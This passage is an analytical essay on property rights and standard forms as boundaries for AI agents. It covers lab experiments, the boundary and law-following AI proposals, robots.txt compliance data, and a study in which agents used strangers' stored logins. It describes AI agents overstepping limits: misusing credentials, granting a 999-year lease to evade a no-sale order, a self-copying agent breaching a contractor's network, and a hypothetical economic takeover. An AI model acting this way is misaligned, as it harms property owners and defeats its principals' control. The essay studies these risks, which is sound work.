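Property rights may also save people from predicting what an owner will do. Bar-Gill and Engel (2020), in *Property is Dummy Proof*, tested this with a game in which a person could take a token from a computer and the computer could take it back. The token was worth 100 to the person and 80 to the computer. Each side also had 40 to spend on taking and kept whatever it did not spend. Players knew the computer would maximise its profit.

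Suppose it costs 40 to take the token. If the player takes it, the computer takes it back, and neither has any money left to continue. The player ends up with nothing, but would have had 40 by leaving the token alone. If it costs only 5, each side can take the token eight times. The player has to think much further ahead, but the right choice is still to leave it alone.

Even when players had to think only one step ahead, a large majority took the token. Players who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to make this mistake. When Bar-Gill and Engel asked afterwards what a player should have done in the first round, most people gave the right answer. In another experiment, participants played a second, slightly different game, and a substantial majority of those who had taken the token in the first game left it alone in the second.

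Bar-Gill and Engel conclude that the law should protect property strongly, because people can respect a strong right without working out a chain of moves and countermoves. This fits the idea that the exclusion rule is easy to apply. But their experiment compared only versions of weak protection, in which players could take the token if they paid, so it did not test how players would behave under a strong right. As Bar-Gill and Engel note, some players may also have taken the token only because there was nothing else to do in the game.

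Other experiments on the strength of protection have had mixed results. In *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, Bar-Gill and Engel (2016) found that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency when people could bargain. In *Experimental Results on Bargaining Under Alternative Property Rights Regimes*, Croson and Johnston found that the rules protecting an object had a significant effect on whether players took it or acquired it by agreement. Strong rights may matter more where people cannot easily make a deal, as with the computer, which could only take the token back.

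### Possession or a colour

Two people who want the same thing can avoid a fight if they both know who should give way. In *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020) studied which signals let people do this. Their 474 participants, mostly students at an Italian university, played a version of the hawk-dove game, which biologists devised to explain how animals compete for territory.

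In each round, two players competed for 50 tokens, and each chose to insist or yield. If only one insisted, that player got all 50. If both insisted, each lost 25, and if both yielded, each got 15. Each person played 30 rounds, each time with a randomly chosen partner from the same group of six.

In theory, any visible difference between the players can prevent fights. If one player in each pair is red and the other blue, everyone can follow the rule that red insists and blue yields. Possession should work the same way, whether the rule is that the player with the tokens keeps them or gives them up. The researchers compared five ways of marking out one player in each pair.

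| What marked out one player | Did the players settle on a rule? |
|---|---|
| Possession of tokens won in a short work task | Yes |
| Possession of tokens won in a treasure hunt | Yes |
| A colour won in a treasure hunt | Yes |
| Possession of tokens that a computer gave out at random | Yes, but less consistently |
| A colour that a computer assigned at random | No |

Whenever possession was the signal, the rule that emerged favoured the player who had the tokens. Biologists have found the same pattern in other animals. The researchers cite a survey in which 84 species followed the rule that the possessor insists and only one followed the reverse.

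To test the random colour, the researchers treated the colour that had prevailed more often in each group's first ten rounds as the one that should insist. This made a rule easier to find, but they still found no clear one, so an overly strict test does not explain the result.

Fabbri and colleagues conclude that possession helps people coordinate better than other signals do. Their results support this when a computer assigned the signal at random. But a colour that players had won worked about as well as possession they had won, and better than possession they had received by chance. How players obtained the signal seems to have mattered at least as much as what the signal was.

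This is a problem for any theory that relies on legibility alone. The random colour was easy to read and identified exactly one player in every pair, yet players could not tell from it who should yield. They also needed a reason to expect others to treat the signal as a claim. Outside the laboratory, law can provide that reason. The students in this experiment may already have had one because they had grown up with property, even though the instructions avoided words such as "owner" and "possession".

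### An experiment on the number of forms

These experiments vary boundaries, titles, signals or the strength of protection, but not the number of property forms. They therefore don't test Merrill and Smith's central claim that a new type of right makes other people's property harder to deal with.

A laboratory version of their watch example could test it. Some players would own watches and could sell rights in them to others. Sellers in some groups would have to choose from three forms, in others from ten, and in others they could create any right they liked. Potential buyers could read the title to a watch before making an offer. The researchers would record how long buyers spent reading, how often they misunderstood what they had bought, and the sellers' frustration costs.

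The most important measurement would be how long buyers spent on watches with ordinary titles. If buyers read those titles more carefully too when people were free to invent rights, the extra reading would be the burden on people like E and F that Merrill and Smith describe. The researchers could also test whether the sale itself causes the extra checking, as Schroeder and Carlson ask, by comparing groups in which someone had sold a Monday right with groups in which the rules allowed such a right but nobody had sold one.

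Giving half of the groups a reliable registry would help to separate the rival theories:

| Theory | Expected result when owners can invent rights |
|---|---|
| Merrill and Smith | Buyers spend more time checking even ordinary watches, and a registry removes only part of this cost |
| Hansmann and Kraakman | Buyers with a reliable registry spend little extra time on ordinary watches |
| Schroeder and Carlson | Buyers spend little extra time, because they already have to check whether the seller owns the watch |

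Other players could act as passers-by who find a watch and decide whether they may pick it up. They should make no more mistakes with ten forms than with three, as long as the rule is still to leave other people's watches alone. If owners could also invent duties for passers-by, the passers-by should make more mistakes.

The titles would have to be real documents that take time to read. If the researchers charged a dollar for each check instead, they would be setting the size of the burden they wanted to measure. The game would also have to run for many rounds, because a list of ten forms is harder to use on the first day than after a year of practice. Even then, students trading watches might behave differently from banks and lawyers, who can use what they learn about a form in thousands of transactions.

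## The case for property as a boundary on AI action

The people in these experiments had all grown up around other people's property. An AI agent has not, but it may be able to respect the same boundaries. Suppose Clara asks an agent to empty her shed by selling everything in it online. The shed holds her old desk, a lawnmower she owns jointly with her brother Daniel, a heater she hires from a shop, and her tenant's bicycle. The agent only has to find out who owns each item and sell those whose owners have agreed to the sale. It doesn't have to work out why anybody wants these things or how much they would mind losing them.

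Developers don't know how to give an AI system a complete account of what people value. Treating property as a boundary on the system's actions would help, because Smith's information hiding would let it avoid many wrongs against people even without information about their wishes.

### Boundaries and laws as limits on AI

The AI researcher Andrew Critch began a series of posts on boundaries in 2022, and *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects them with related work. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between two regions. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a digital firewall and the fence around a family's yard. He builds his definition on the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens the inside of a system from the outside. If *B* is the state of the blanket, *I* the inside and *O* the outside, then *P(I, O | B) =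 P(I | B) × P(O | B)*. Once you know what is happening at the fence, you can learn nothing more about the yard by watching the street. Critch thinks boundaries are more fundamental than preferences and a better basis for relations between people and AI.

Many property lines are not boundaries in Critch's sense, and he warns that he doesn't just mean an arbitrary constraint or social norm. For example, Clara's desk and the hired heater are behind the same door, and only the law treats them differently.

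David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, wanted to use boundaries to test whether an AI system is safe. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he proposed that people formally check a system's policy against a detailed model of the world before deploying it. He hoped to find a set of features that people can understand, such that keeping them all close to zero would make humanity's survival very likely. Boundary violations were his leading candidate for these features. He also observed that laws, which draw increasingly formal "bright lines" around bad things, seem to have done much to reduce them. He has since called the draft largely outdated and replaced it with a research programme, Safeguarded AI.

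In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), davidad is mainly concerned with boundaries around humans. He wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and perhaps excluding them from cooperation. Property comes up only in a comment by a reader, miyazono, who suggests that boundaries could formalise property rights too, although local law and custom would have to settle which of several possible boundaries counts. Developers could then build systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects.

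Other proposals start from existing law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI systems can read laws in ordinary language, search for changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases, so programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into code, as earlier writers imagined. They give priority to central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and don't insist that AI agents follow every law. They think the case is strongest in government.

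O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as a limit partly because democratic law is more legitimate than values a company has chosen. Their other reasons relate to legibility: people broadly agree on where to find the law, its rules are usually clearer than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about it. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) repeats these reasons in its summary of the proposal. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, a 2019 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, already called it commonplace to say that autonomous agents must follow human norms and laws.

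None of these writers bases a proposal on the numerus clausus. Critch and davidad start from causes and effects in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues start from law in general. The link to property forms is an inference from Merrill and Smith's theory. An AI agent is a stranger to almost everything it deals with, so if standard forms help strangers understand property, they may help agents too. Property law would matter to a law-following agent in any case, because it can't obey the laws against theft and trespass without knowing who owns what.

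### Four conditions

An agent can use property as a boundary only if it meets four conditions, and standard forms help more with some than with others.

| Condition | In Clara's shed | Do standard forms help? |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the rule requires | Can the agent sell things that Clara only hires? | Yes for buying and selling, much less for keeping off |
| Find where the line runs | Which of these things are Clara's? | Hardly |
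| Tell whether the right person consented | Who has to agree to the sale of the mower? | Yes, but they don't show that a message is genuine |
| Comply | Will the agent sell the bicycle if Clara insists? | Very little |

The agent needs to know only the exclusion rule to leave the bicycle alone, and AI systems have presumably met that rule many times in their training data. To sell things, it must also know that hiring the heater gives Clara the use of it but no right to sell it, and that she can sell her own share in the mower but not Daniel's. Standard forms help here because a language model has probably seen thousands of descriptions of a lease, but none of a right that two neighbours invented last week.

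The agent may still be unsure what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for it to decide. It could rely on its own reading, but that might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions. Or it could predict how a court would rule, as long as it didn't count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. A closed list of property forms should make prediction easier, because the court will probably choose a known form. But prediction can still be hard. An agent that read "from month to month" in Ruza Berrisford's tenancy agreement would have had to predict that the court would treat it as a ninety-year term.

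**Finding the line.** An agent can know all the rules of co-ownership and still not know that Daniel paid for half the mower. People learn such things from receipts, registries, fences and possession. Ohio's grid and Benin's land registry dealt with this kind of problem, and neither depended on a short list of forms. An agent that works only through a computer misses many of the physical signs. The tenant may have chained her bicycle to the wall with her own lock, but Clara's photograph doesn't show that the bicycle is hers. The application costs that Sarnoff describes could therefore be higher for an agent than for someone standing in the shed.

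Checking consent may be where property forms have most to add to the boundary proposals. When Lakin asked for an example, davidad described a surgeon who cuts into a patient to remove a tumour. The patient has agreed, but a system that only protected boundaries would stop the surgery. davidad credits Critch with a fuller vision of "boundary protocols" that would allow for such cases, but doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

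Property law has many rules of this kind for things and land. A tenant can let a visitor into the house, an owner can sell a desk, and co-owners must both agree to sell the whole of what they share. As with the courier, an agent that knows the form knows whom to ask, in this case Daniel as well as Clara. But the form cannot show whether an email that says "fine, sell it" really came from Daniel.

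O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons why agents may not follow the law by default. First, developers can't yet guarantee that an AI system will do what its user intends, so an agent may break a law that Clara wants it to obey. Second, an agent that always did what Clara intended would sell the bicycle illegally if she told it to. They call such an agent an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that suits its user. Clear property lines could help a henchman judge more accurately which ones it could cross unnoticed, but they would also make it easier for the tenant to prove that the agent had crossed one.

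The threat of damages might make users choose better agents. Some participants in the workshop that Lawfare describes thought courts could adapt the rules that make employers liable for their employees. Others doubted this because AI companies insure themselves, and insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity. Few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human staff, who can fear prison or disgrace. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents tested before a government uses them. Some force is also necessary, according to davidad. In a remark quoted in *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, he calls for a "night watchman" whose only task might be to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors.

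The closed list limits agents in one way even if they don't cooperate. If Clara's agent sells somebody the right to use her desk on Mondays, the courts won't enforce that right against the desk's next owner, whatever the agent intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a comparable rule for contracts, which would let people cancel a bad bargain that a henchman had talked them into. But these rules only remove the legal effect of what an agent does, so they can't recover a bicycle from a buyer who has disappeared.

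### Does the agent have to read the line?

The henchman and the experiment with random colours both show that legibility is not enough. Players in the experiment could read the colours easily but did not turn them into a rule.

The agent also doesn't always have to identify the property boundary itself. Mark Miller, a computer security researcher whose work the compilation describes, wants software to give each process only the permissions it should have and to enforce them with cryptography. An agent without the password to the tenant's bank account can't empty the account, even if it understands ownership badly. An agent that can't tell who owns the heater can also stop and ask Clara, although having to ask may make it less useful to her.

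Somebody still has to know where the property boundary is. The person who sets the permissions has to decide which accounts and files the agent may touch, and Clara has to remember that she hired the heater. The agent's own ability to recognize boundaries matters most where nobody has set permissions in advance, such as in a market with thousands of unfamiliar sellers.

### If machines can read any terms

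AI may also weaken the case for the closed list of property forms by making titles cheaper to check. Under Merrill and Smith's model, the law should allow more forms when rights become easier to measure. In their example, a ban on rights to use a watch only on Mondays stops making sense once checking costs each owner less than $0.10, and an AI system might read a title for less than that.

One problem with this objection is that AI should also make it cheaper to combine existing forms. If AI gave good legal advice to people who can't afford a lawyer, they would lose less by being unable to create a new form.

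In the invented figures used earlier to explain the model, adding a fourth form reduced frustration costs by 8 but added 12 in measurement costs. If AI halves the added measurement costs to 6, the fourth form becomes worthwhile. But if AI also makes standard forms easier to combine, so that the fourth form reduces frustration costs by only 4, the law should still leave it out. The theory therefore doesn't imply that better AI always justifies a longer list. That depends on whether AI's ability to read unusual rights improves faster than its ability to combine standard ones.

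AI would also make unusual rights cheaper to write. A owns one watch and once needed a lawyer to draft his Monday right. With an agent, he could offer different terms to every customer, and so could the other ninety-nine owners. Each owner would still ignore most of the trouble his terms caused the others. The total time spent reading titles could rise even if each title took a second to read.

Faster reading doesn't settle what unclear words mean, either. If a right lasts "until the war ends", the buyer's AI system and the seller's may each read the whole document and give different dates. Only a court can decide between them with authority. Courts have often already decided such questions for old forms, but the first people to use a new form may have to pay for the lawsuit.

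Hansmann and Kraakman's problem of verification also remains. With no registry to check, an AI system can read everything Paul shows Quentin about the bronze and still miss Nora's right if Paul leaves her letter in a drawer.

Finally, people have to live with the rights that their agents buy. Clara's agent might understand forty pages of special terms about her house, but her guests, builders and future tenants may not have an agent to ask, and a judge may have to explain the terms in a dispute. If Clara relies on a summary, she also has to trust whoever supplied the AI system. These problems are a good reason to keep rules simple for passers-by, but a weaker reason to restrict rights that only companies with capable AI systems trade among themselves. Those systems' ability to read complex terms easily could justify a longer list of permitted forms for such rights, provided there was a reliable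 registry. Dorfman's objection that strangers have no say in these rights would still apply.

### Standard pieces, hidden results

Standard forms can also hide what an agent is doing. Suppose a landlord tells an agent that it may manage a house but not sell it. The agent grants a 999-year lease for a large upfront payment and rent of £1 a year. A lease is a standard form, and any property lawyer would understand this one, yet it transfers nearly as much of the landlord's interest in the house as a sale would.

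More elaborate versions could use a trust, several companies and a chain of subleases. A supervisor who approved each document because its form was familiar might miss their combined effect. This risk comes from the same freedom to combine forms that Merrill and Smith compare to grammar.

A defender can reply that the forms still make the result easier to work out. Someone who knows what a lease does can tell which rights the landlord still has, and another AI system could do the same for a long chain of transactions. That seems right, but somebody has to look at the whole chain. The closed list was never meant to show an owner whether a transaction was wise or whether an agent had followed the spirit of its instructions.

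### Harm that crosses no line

An agent can respect everyone's property and still do great damage. It can lie, ruin a reputation or give dangerous medical advice without touching anything that belongs to somebody else. It can also buy a town's only pharmacy from a willing seller and close it, using the rights that property law gives an owner.

The boundary proposals have the same gap. Lakin and davidad agree that clean air and water would need separate rules. According to the compilation, davidad also thinks protecting boundaries could help prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

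A comment on the compilation gives a more extreme case, in which AI systems take over the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining the machines. Everybody starves, though no AI system has crossed a boundary. The compilation's author replies that the systems might have promised to support people, in which case stopping would be a kind of theft.

Property mostly requires strangers to keep away. Duties to provide food, repair machines or rescue people have to come from contracts, statutes or other parts of the law. If an AI system stopped doing work it had promised to do, property lawyers would call that a breach of contract, not a violation of property rights. The difference matters because a promise binds only whoever made it, so property law would leave a system that had promised nothing free to stop.

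Respecting property can also help an owner do wrong. An AI agent that took bookings for a segregated American hotel could have respected the owner's right to exclude and helped him turn away Black travellers. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes requires immoral ones. They present law as one limit among several, and property should have no larger role. An agent that respects property is safer than an otherwise identical agent that doesn't, at least in ordinary conditions, which is a reason to include property among those limits.

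### Who sent the agent?

The tenant has a different problem when she finds her bicycle for sale online. She needs to find out who is behind the agent that listed it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* that this can be difficult because AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, merge and disappear.

In one hypothetical case, a man lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the plan.

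Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each action to a responsible human, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another, so that the law can punish or reward the agent that acted. They think the law will need both, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews.

One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Its human owners would have to be identifiable, and an act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it was made with a digital certificate unique to that company. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other agents. An agent might be able to order supplies, for example, but not borrow money.

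The certificate is meant to solve the thin problem, and Arbel and colleagues rely on property to solve the thick one. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. Its managers would therefore have a reason to share control only with agents whose goals matched theirs, and A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of resources. Those that survived would act like single agents with stable goals, and the risk of paying damages would give them a reason to obey the law.

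O'Keefe and colleagues are more cautious about the legal status of AI. They want AI agents to have legal duties but do not argue for legal personhood or rights. An A-corp would have property to lose, which would make it easier to deter, but that property would also give the AI systems that run it more power.

The A-corp resembles a property form in some ways. It would give strangers a standard kind of entity to deal with and a registry to check, so they wouldn't have to investigate how its agents were organised. But the certificate matters only when an agent's action needs legal recognition. An agent that breaks into a network doesn't need a certificate, and Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption of A-corps would not be enough. Even if an A-corp offered a bicycle for sale, the buyer would learn from the certificate only which A-corp was offering it and who owned the A-corp, and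 would still have to find out who owned the bicycle.

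## How web crawlers treat standard permission signals

A web crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies what it finds, for example to build a search engine or collect training data for AI models. Crawlers visit too many sites for their operators to negotiate with each owner, so site owners publish permission signals, which are machine-readable statements of what automated visitors may do with a site or work. The best-known signal is a text file called robots.txt.

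### How robots.txt works

Suppose Nora, the sculptor, puts photographs of her bronzes on a website. She doesn't want OpenAI to train models on them, but it may have her press releases. OpenAI's crawler for training data is called GPTBot, so she writes:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The first line names the crawler. The second is a request to stay off the whole site, because the path of every page begins with a slash. The third makes an exception for the press folder.

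Martijn Koster devised the system in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted a formal version in 2022. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, set out what a crawler should do:

1. Download the file from a fixed place, the site's address followed by /robots.txt.
2. Look for a group of rules under its own name.
3. If there is none, follow the group marked with an asterisk, which is for all other crawlers. If that is missing too, no rules apply.
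4. Before fetching a page, find the longest rule that matches the page's path. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

Both of Nora's rules match a press release, but the longer path, "/press/", takes precedence over "/", so GPTBot may fetch the release. In Sarnoff's terms, the application cost is very low, because a crawler always has its own name and the address of the page it is about to request.

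Nora's file doesn't restrict any other crawler. If she had no file, GPTBot could go anywhere too. Crawlers are therefore allowed in unless a file restricts them, which is the reverse of the exclusion rule.

A robots.txt file can't keep anyone out. Koster and colleagues state that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise site owners to protect private pages with a real security measure, such as a login. They also warn that listing a private page in the file shows everyone where it is.

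### Short menus and free text

Nora can use robots.txt to say which crawlers may fetch which pages, but not what their operators may do with the copies. Many crawlers have several purposes, so a site that blocks one to avoid AI training may also disappear from search results. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new permission system, reports that these multipurpose crawlers make more than a third of the requests whose purpose is known.

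Nora could explain exactly what she wants in her site's terms of service. But every site can write its own terms, so an operator whose crawler visits a million sites would have to interpret a million documents. A language model could read them quickly, but unclear clauses would still be a problem.

For the photographs themselves, Nora could choose a licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation that offers six standard copyright licences. All six require users to credit the author. They differ in whether they allow commercial use, and in whether people may share adapted versions freely, only under the same licence, or not at all. Anyone who knows the licences can tell from the letters "CC BY-NC" that Nora wants credit and forbids commercial use, though people can still disagree about what counts as commercial. If she wanted to allow commercial use only by small galleries, she would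 have to write her own terms.

The IETF has been trying to produce a similar menu for AI. At its April 2026 meeting, one participant proposed that a site's terms of use should prevail whenever they conflicted with a machine-readable preference. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record two objections. The first was that a site writes its terms alone, unlike a negotiated contract. The second was that giving those terms priority would defeat the purpose of a machine-readable signal. If the proposal had succeeded, a careful operator would have had to read every site's terms anyway.

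### How many categories?

The IETF's working group on AI preferences began in January 2025. Its July draft had five categories of use, and its September draft had four. The group then sought final approval for its drafts but failed to get it. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains one of the main objections, that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Asking people not to use AI on a page is like asking them not to use a particular programming language. Search engines use AI at many stages, so a broad refusal could also affect search.

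The group next tried to define categories by purpose, such as training a general-purpose model or helping people search. It also debated a catch-all category for "automated processing". According to IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of the November meetings, supporters wanted to spare site owners from listing every possible use. Opponents feared that a general refusal would cover screen readers and other tools for disabled people. One participant warned against making the categories too specific, recalling that few people had adopted the very specific preferences defined by an earlier IETF group. The meeting reached no agreement on the catch-all.

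By March 2026 the chairs had settled for what IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), also AI-generated, calls a "Minimum Viable Product". The August draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has only two categories: training AI models that generate content, and search. A site can allow, refuse or say nothing about each use, which makes nine possible statements. A third category would make 27. The group has not yet agreed on even these two categories.

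Such a short list frustrates some owners' wishes. Suppose the owner of a recipe site wants to appear in search results but doesn't want chatbots to look up her recipes and rewrite them in their answers. She can allow search, which the draft defines to exclude summaries, and refuse training. A chatbot's operator can't learn from either choice whether it may use her recipes in an answer. Participants in April had pressed for a category that would cover this, partly because publishers were losing visitors and partly because chatbots produced "Frankenstein recipes", but the August draft doesn't include one.

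The group has found the definitions as hard to settle as the number of categories. In April it discussed whether a spam filter should count as an AI model, and whether a search engine could translate an extract. Most people in the room preferred a broad definition of training that covered AI models generally, but the August draft again covers only models that generate content. Anyone who wants another category must get the IETF to approve a new standard, much as the numerus clausus leaves new property forms to the legislature.

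Some AI companies have gone ahead with a single category. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft that would let a site state its wishes about AI training under one name in robots.txt, `__usage_ai-training`, instead of naming each company's crawler. The draft reuses the existing "allow" and "disallow" lines, which helps because Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). Fox (2026) reports in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that Anthropic has also promised to follow the signal, and expects it to come into use in early 2027.

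The same opt-out line will mean slightly different things at different companies. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google it will also cover grounding, in which Gemini consults web pages while preparing an answer. German lawyers would recognise this as *Typenzwang* without *Typenfixierung*, a listed type without fixed content. A site owner can learn the signal once but still has to check how each company interprets it.

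Older signals also remain in use. In March 2026 the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommended thirteen opt-out techniques in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Each one may be easy to read, but a publisher may need several to reach every crawler.

### What the server logs show

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tests whether crawlers obey robots.txt files. The Duke University researchers collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites between 12 February and 29 March 2025, including requests from 130 bots that identified themselves by name.

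For the experiment, the researchers used one busy site and changed its robots.txt file every two weeks. The ordinary file, which they had tested in January, disallowed only three addresses. The next specified a 30-second wait between requests. Another limited most bots to a single folder, and the last disallowed the entire site for most bots. At the university's request, the last two files exempted eight bots, including Googlebot.

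The table gives average compliance for the main types of bot. Compliance with the delay is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Compliance with the other two rules is the share of requests that robots.txt allowed. Bots may always fetch that file, so a bot that fetched nothing else during the complete ban scored 100%.

| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | Use one folder | Stay out |
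|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, which fetch pages for users | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Collectors of AI training data | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Crawlers for search-optimisation companies | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Browsers running without a screen, often used for scraping | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules become stricter. The averages fit this conclusion, but they are a poor measure of how bots responded to the rules. The command to wait between requests had the highest compliance, even though it isn't part of the official standard. This was largely because many bots already left gaps of 30 seconds before the command was introduced.

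The researchers also compared each bot's behaviour with its behaviour under the ordinary file. Six bots became significantly more compliant under the mildest rule, which asked for a delay. Twelve did so under each of the two stricter rules, which confined bots to one folder or asked them to stay out. Some of the changes were tiny, however. Go-http-client, a general programming tool, still scored only about 1% under the complete ban.

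The averages for the strict rules may also be too low, because they give more weight to bots that make more requests, and a bot that obeys a ban makes very few. The 19% average for search engines under the complete ban is especially doubtful. The five search engine crawlers that the study lists individually all scored at least 36%, so other crawlers must have pulled the average down. These may include some that the file exempted, which were breaking no rule.

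Compliance varied widely among crawlers. Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot scored 100% under both strict rules, one confining crawlers to a single folder and the other banning them entirely. GPTBot scored 31% under the folder rule and 100% under the ban. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, made no promise to respect robots.txt and scored 0% and 3%. Apple says that Applebot respects the file, but it scored 4% under the ban. In an earlier, smaller test that Kim and colleagues cite, promises matched behavior more closely. Six AI crawlers promised to comply and did, while Bytespider did neither.

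In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 bots did not fetch the robots.txt file, though some may have used a stored copy. Impostors account for some of the disobedience, because a crawler chooses the name it gives and can pretend to be a favoured one. The researchers found signs of this for 18 bots, but the numbers were small. For example, only 33 of the 9,103 requests under Googlebot's name looked suspicious.

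ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when ChatGPT users need them, scored 100% under Duke's complete ban. This was one of the best results from early 2025, but it may already be out of date. In August 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reported new data showing the bot reaching sites that had disallowed it. According to OpenAI's documentation, robots.txt may not apply to such visits. Fox finds that robots.txt works for training and search crawlers but that most fetchers acting for a user ignore it. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) gives a lower figure for Europe, where 15% of AI fetchers ignored the file.

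These reports and the Duke experiment cover different sites, so they don't measure a change precisely. But "Disallow: /" was as easy to read in 2026 as in 2025. Software can read a signal correctly and still ignore it if its operator decides that the signal doesn't apply or isn't worth obeying.

### A request is not a property right

A permission signal resembles a right in rem in that a site owner can address it to every crawler at once, including those she has never heard of. But robots.txt by itself binds nobody. Keller and Thomson likewise say that anyone who receives a preference expressed in their vocabulary is free to decide whether to follow it.

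Participants in the IETF's November 2025 meetings disagreed about whether European law would attach legal consequences to permission signals. One expected the European Commission to treat the new vocabulary as binding on AI companies, while Keller disputed that current European law made any of it mandatory. Creative Commons licences have a stronger legal basis because they give permission under copyright, so someone who goes beyond the licence may infringe an existing right. The crawler figures therefore can't show how often software would respect an enforceable property right.

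A signal may also come from the wrong person. If a gallery shows Nora's photographs on its own website, a crawler will find the gallery's robots.txt file, not hers. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, and it may or may not reflect somebody else's wishes. A crawler can't tell from "Allow: /" whether Nora agreed, whereas a courier can tell from a lease that the tenant has the right to let him in.

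Companies program most crawlers either to check the file or to ignore it, so these compliance rates mainly measure companies' choices. An AI agent that finds the same file during a task may have to decide for itself whether to respect it.

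## How AI agents treat ownership and access limits

AI agents that buy, edit, delete or log in for their users come across other people's accounts and files. Suppose Clara and Daniel share an agent that keeps notes on its earlier work for both of them. Clara asks it to order a lamp, and the only shopping password in its notes is Daniel's. If the agent uses that password, Daniel pays for Clara's lamp.

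### Someone else's password

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nearly this situation in a simulation of shopping, email and other apps with 99 invented users. They gave each agent notes containing its user's passwords, but replaced one with a working login that belonged to somebody else. The agent could always look up the right password with another tool, so it needed only an extra step to leave the stranger's account alone. Seven models each attempted the same 35 tasks with each version of the notes.

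| How the notes presented the logins | Runs that used the stranger's login (of 245) | Range across the seven models (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| A list of logins with no owners | 209 | 28 to 33 |
| The same list, with the owner's name in brackets after each login | 116 | 0 to 28 |
| The list with names, plus a warning that some earlier sessions were for other users | 47 | 0 to 23 |
| Sentences about earlier sessions, with no owners | 60 | 0 to 20 |
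| The same sentences, naming the person each session was for | 1 | 0 to 1 |

The last two versions differ only in the owners' names. Across 305 matched pairs, including some from an earlier set of tasks, naming the owners cut misuse from 92 runs to 1. Nearly all of the improvement came from four models, because the other three had little misuse even without the names. The agents weren't just comparing names with usernames, because naming the owner also reduced misuse when the usernames were phone numbers. In those tests, two models each used the stranger's login in 17 of 35 runs without the owner's name and in none with it.

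This is good evidence that clearer ownership changes what agents do, because the login and the task stayed the same. But a name in brackets worked much less well than a name in a sentence, even though both contain the same information. Claude Sonnet 5 used the stranger's login in 31 runs without the bracketed name and 28 with it. How clear ownership is to an agent seems to depend on both whether a note names the owner and how it presents the name.

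A general rule also helped less than naming the login's owner. The researchers told three models to use a stored login only if it belonged to the person they were working for. Misuse fell from 31 runs to 13 for a DeepSeek model, from 28 to 18 for GPT-5.4 and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet. This result fits Sarnoff's distinction between learning a rule and applying it, because the agents had the rule but had to apply it to a login that didn't show whose it was.

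A note that names an owner is only as reliable as whoever wrote it, which was also the courier's problem with the note on the tenant's door. When the notes wrongly named the user as the owner, DeepSeek and Sonnet used the stranger's login in 13 to 32 of 35 runs, depending on the wording.

None of these figures measures how often agents misuse passwords in practice. So and colleagues deliberately chose a risky setup, in which the notes lacked the right password and the list's heading invited the agent to log in. When they put the user's own login next to the stranger's, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and to none for Sonnet. They also let agents draw notes from a shared store of 763 logins. Strangers' logins turned up for 85% of the apps the tasks needed, but DeepSeek used one in at most 3 of 60 runs unless the researchers reworded the notes as the user's own records.

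### What the user allowed

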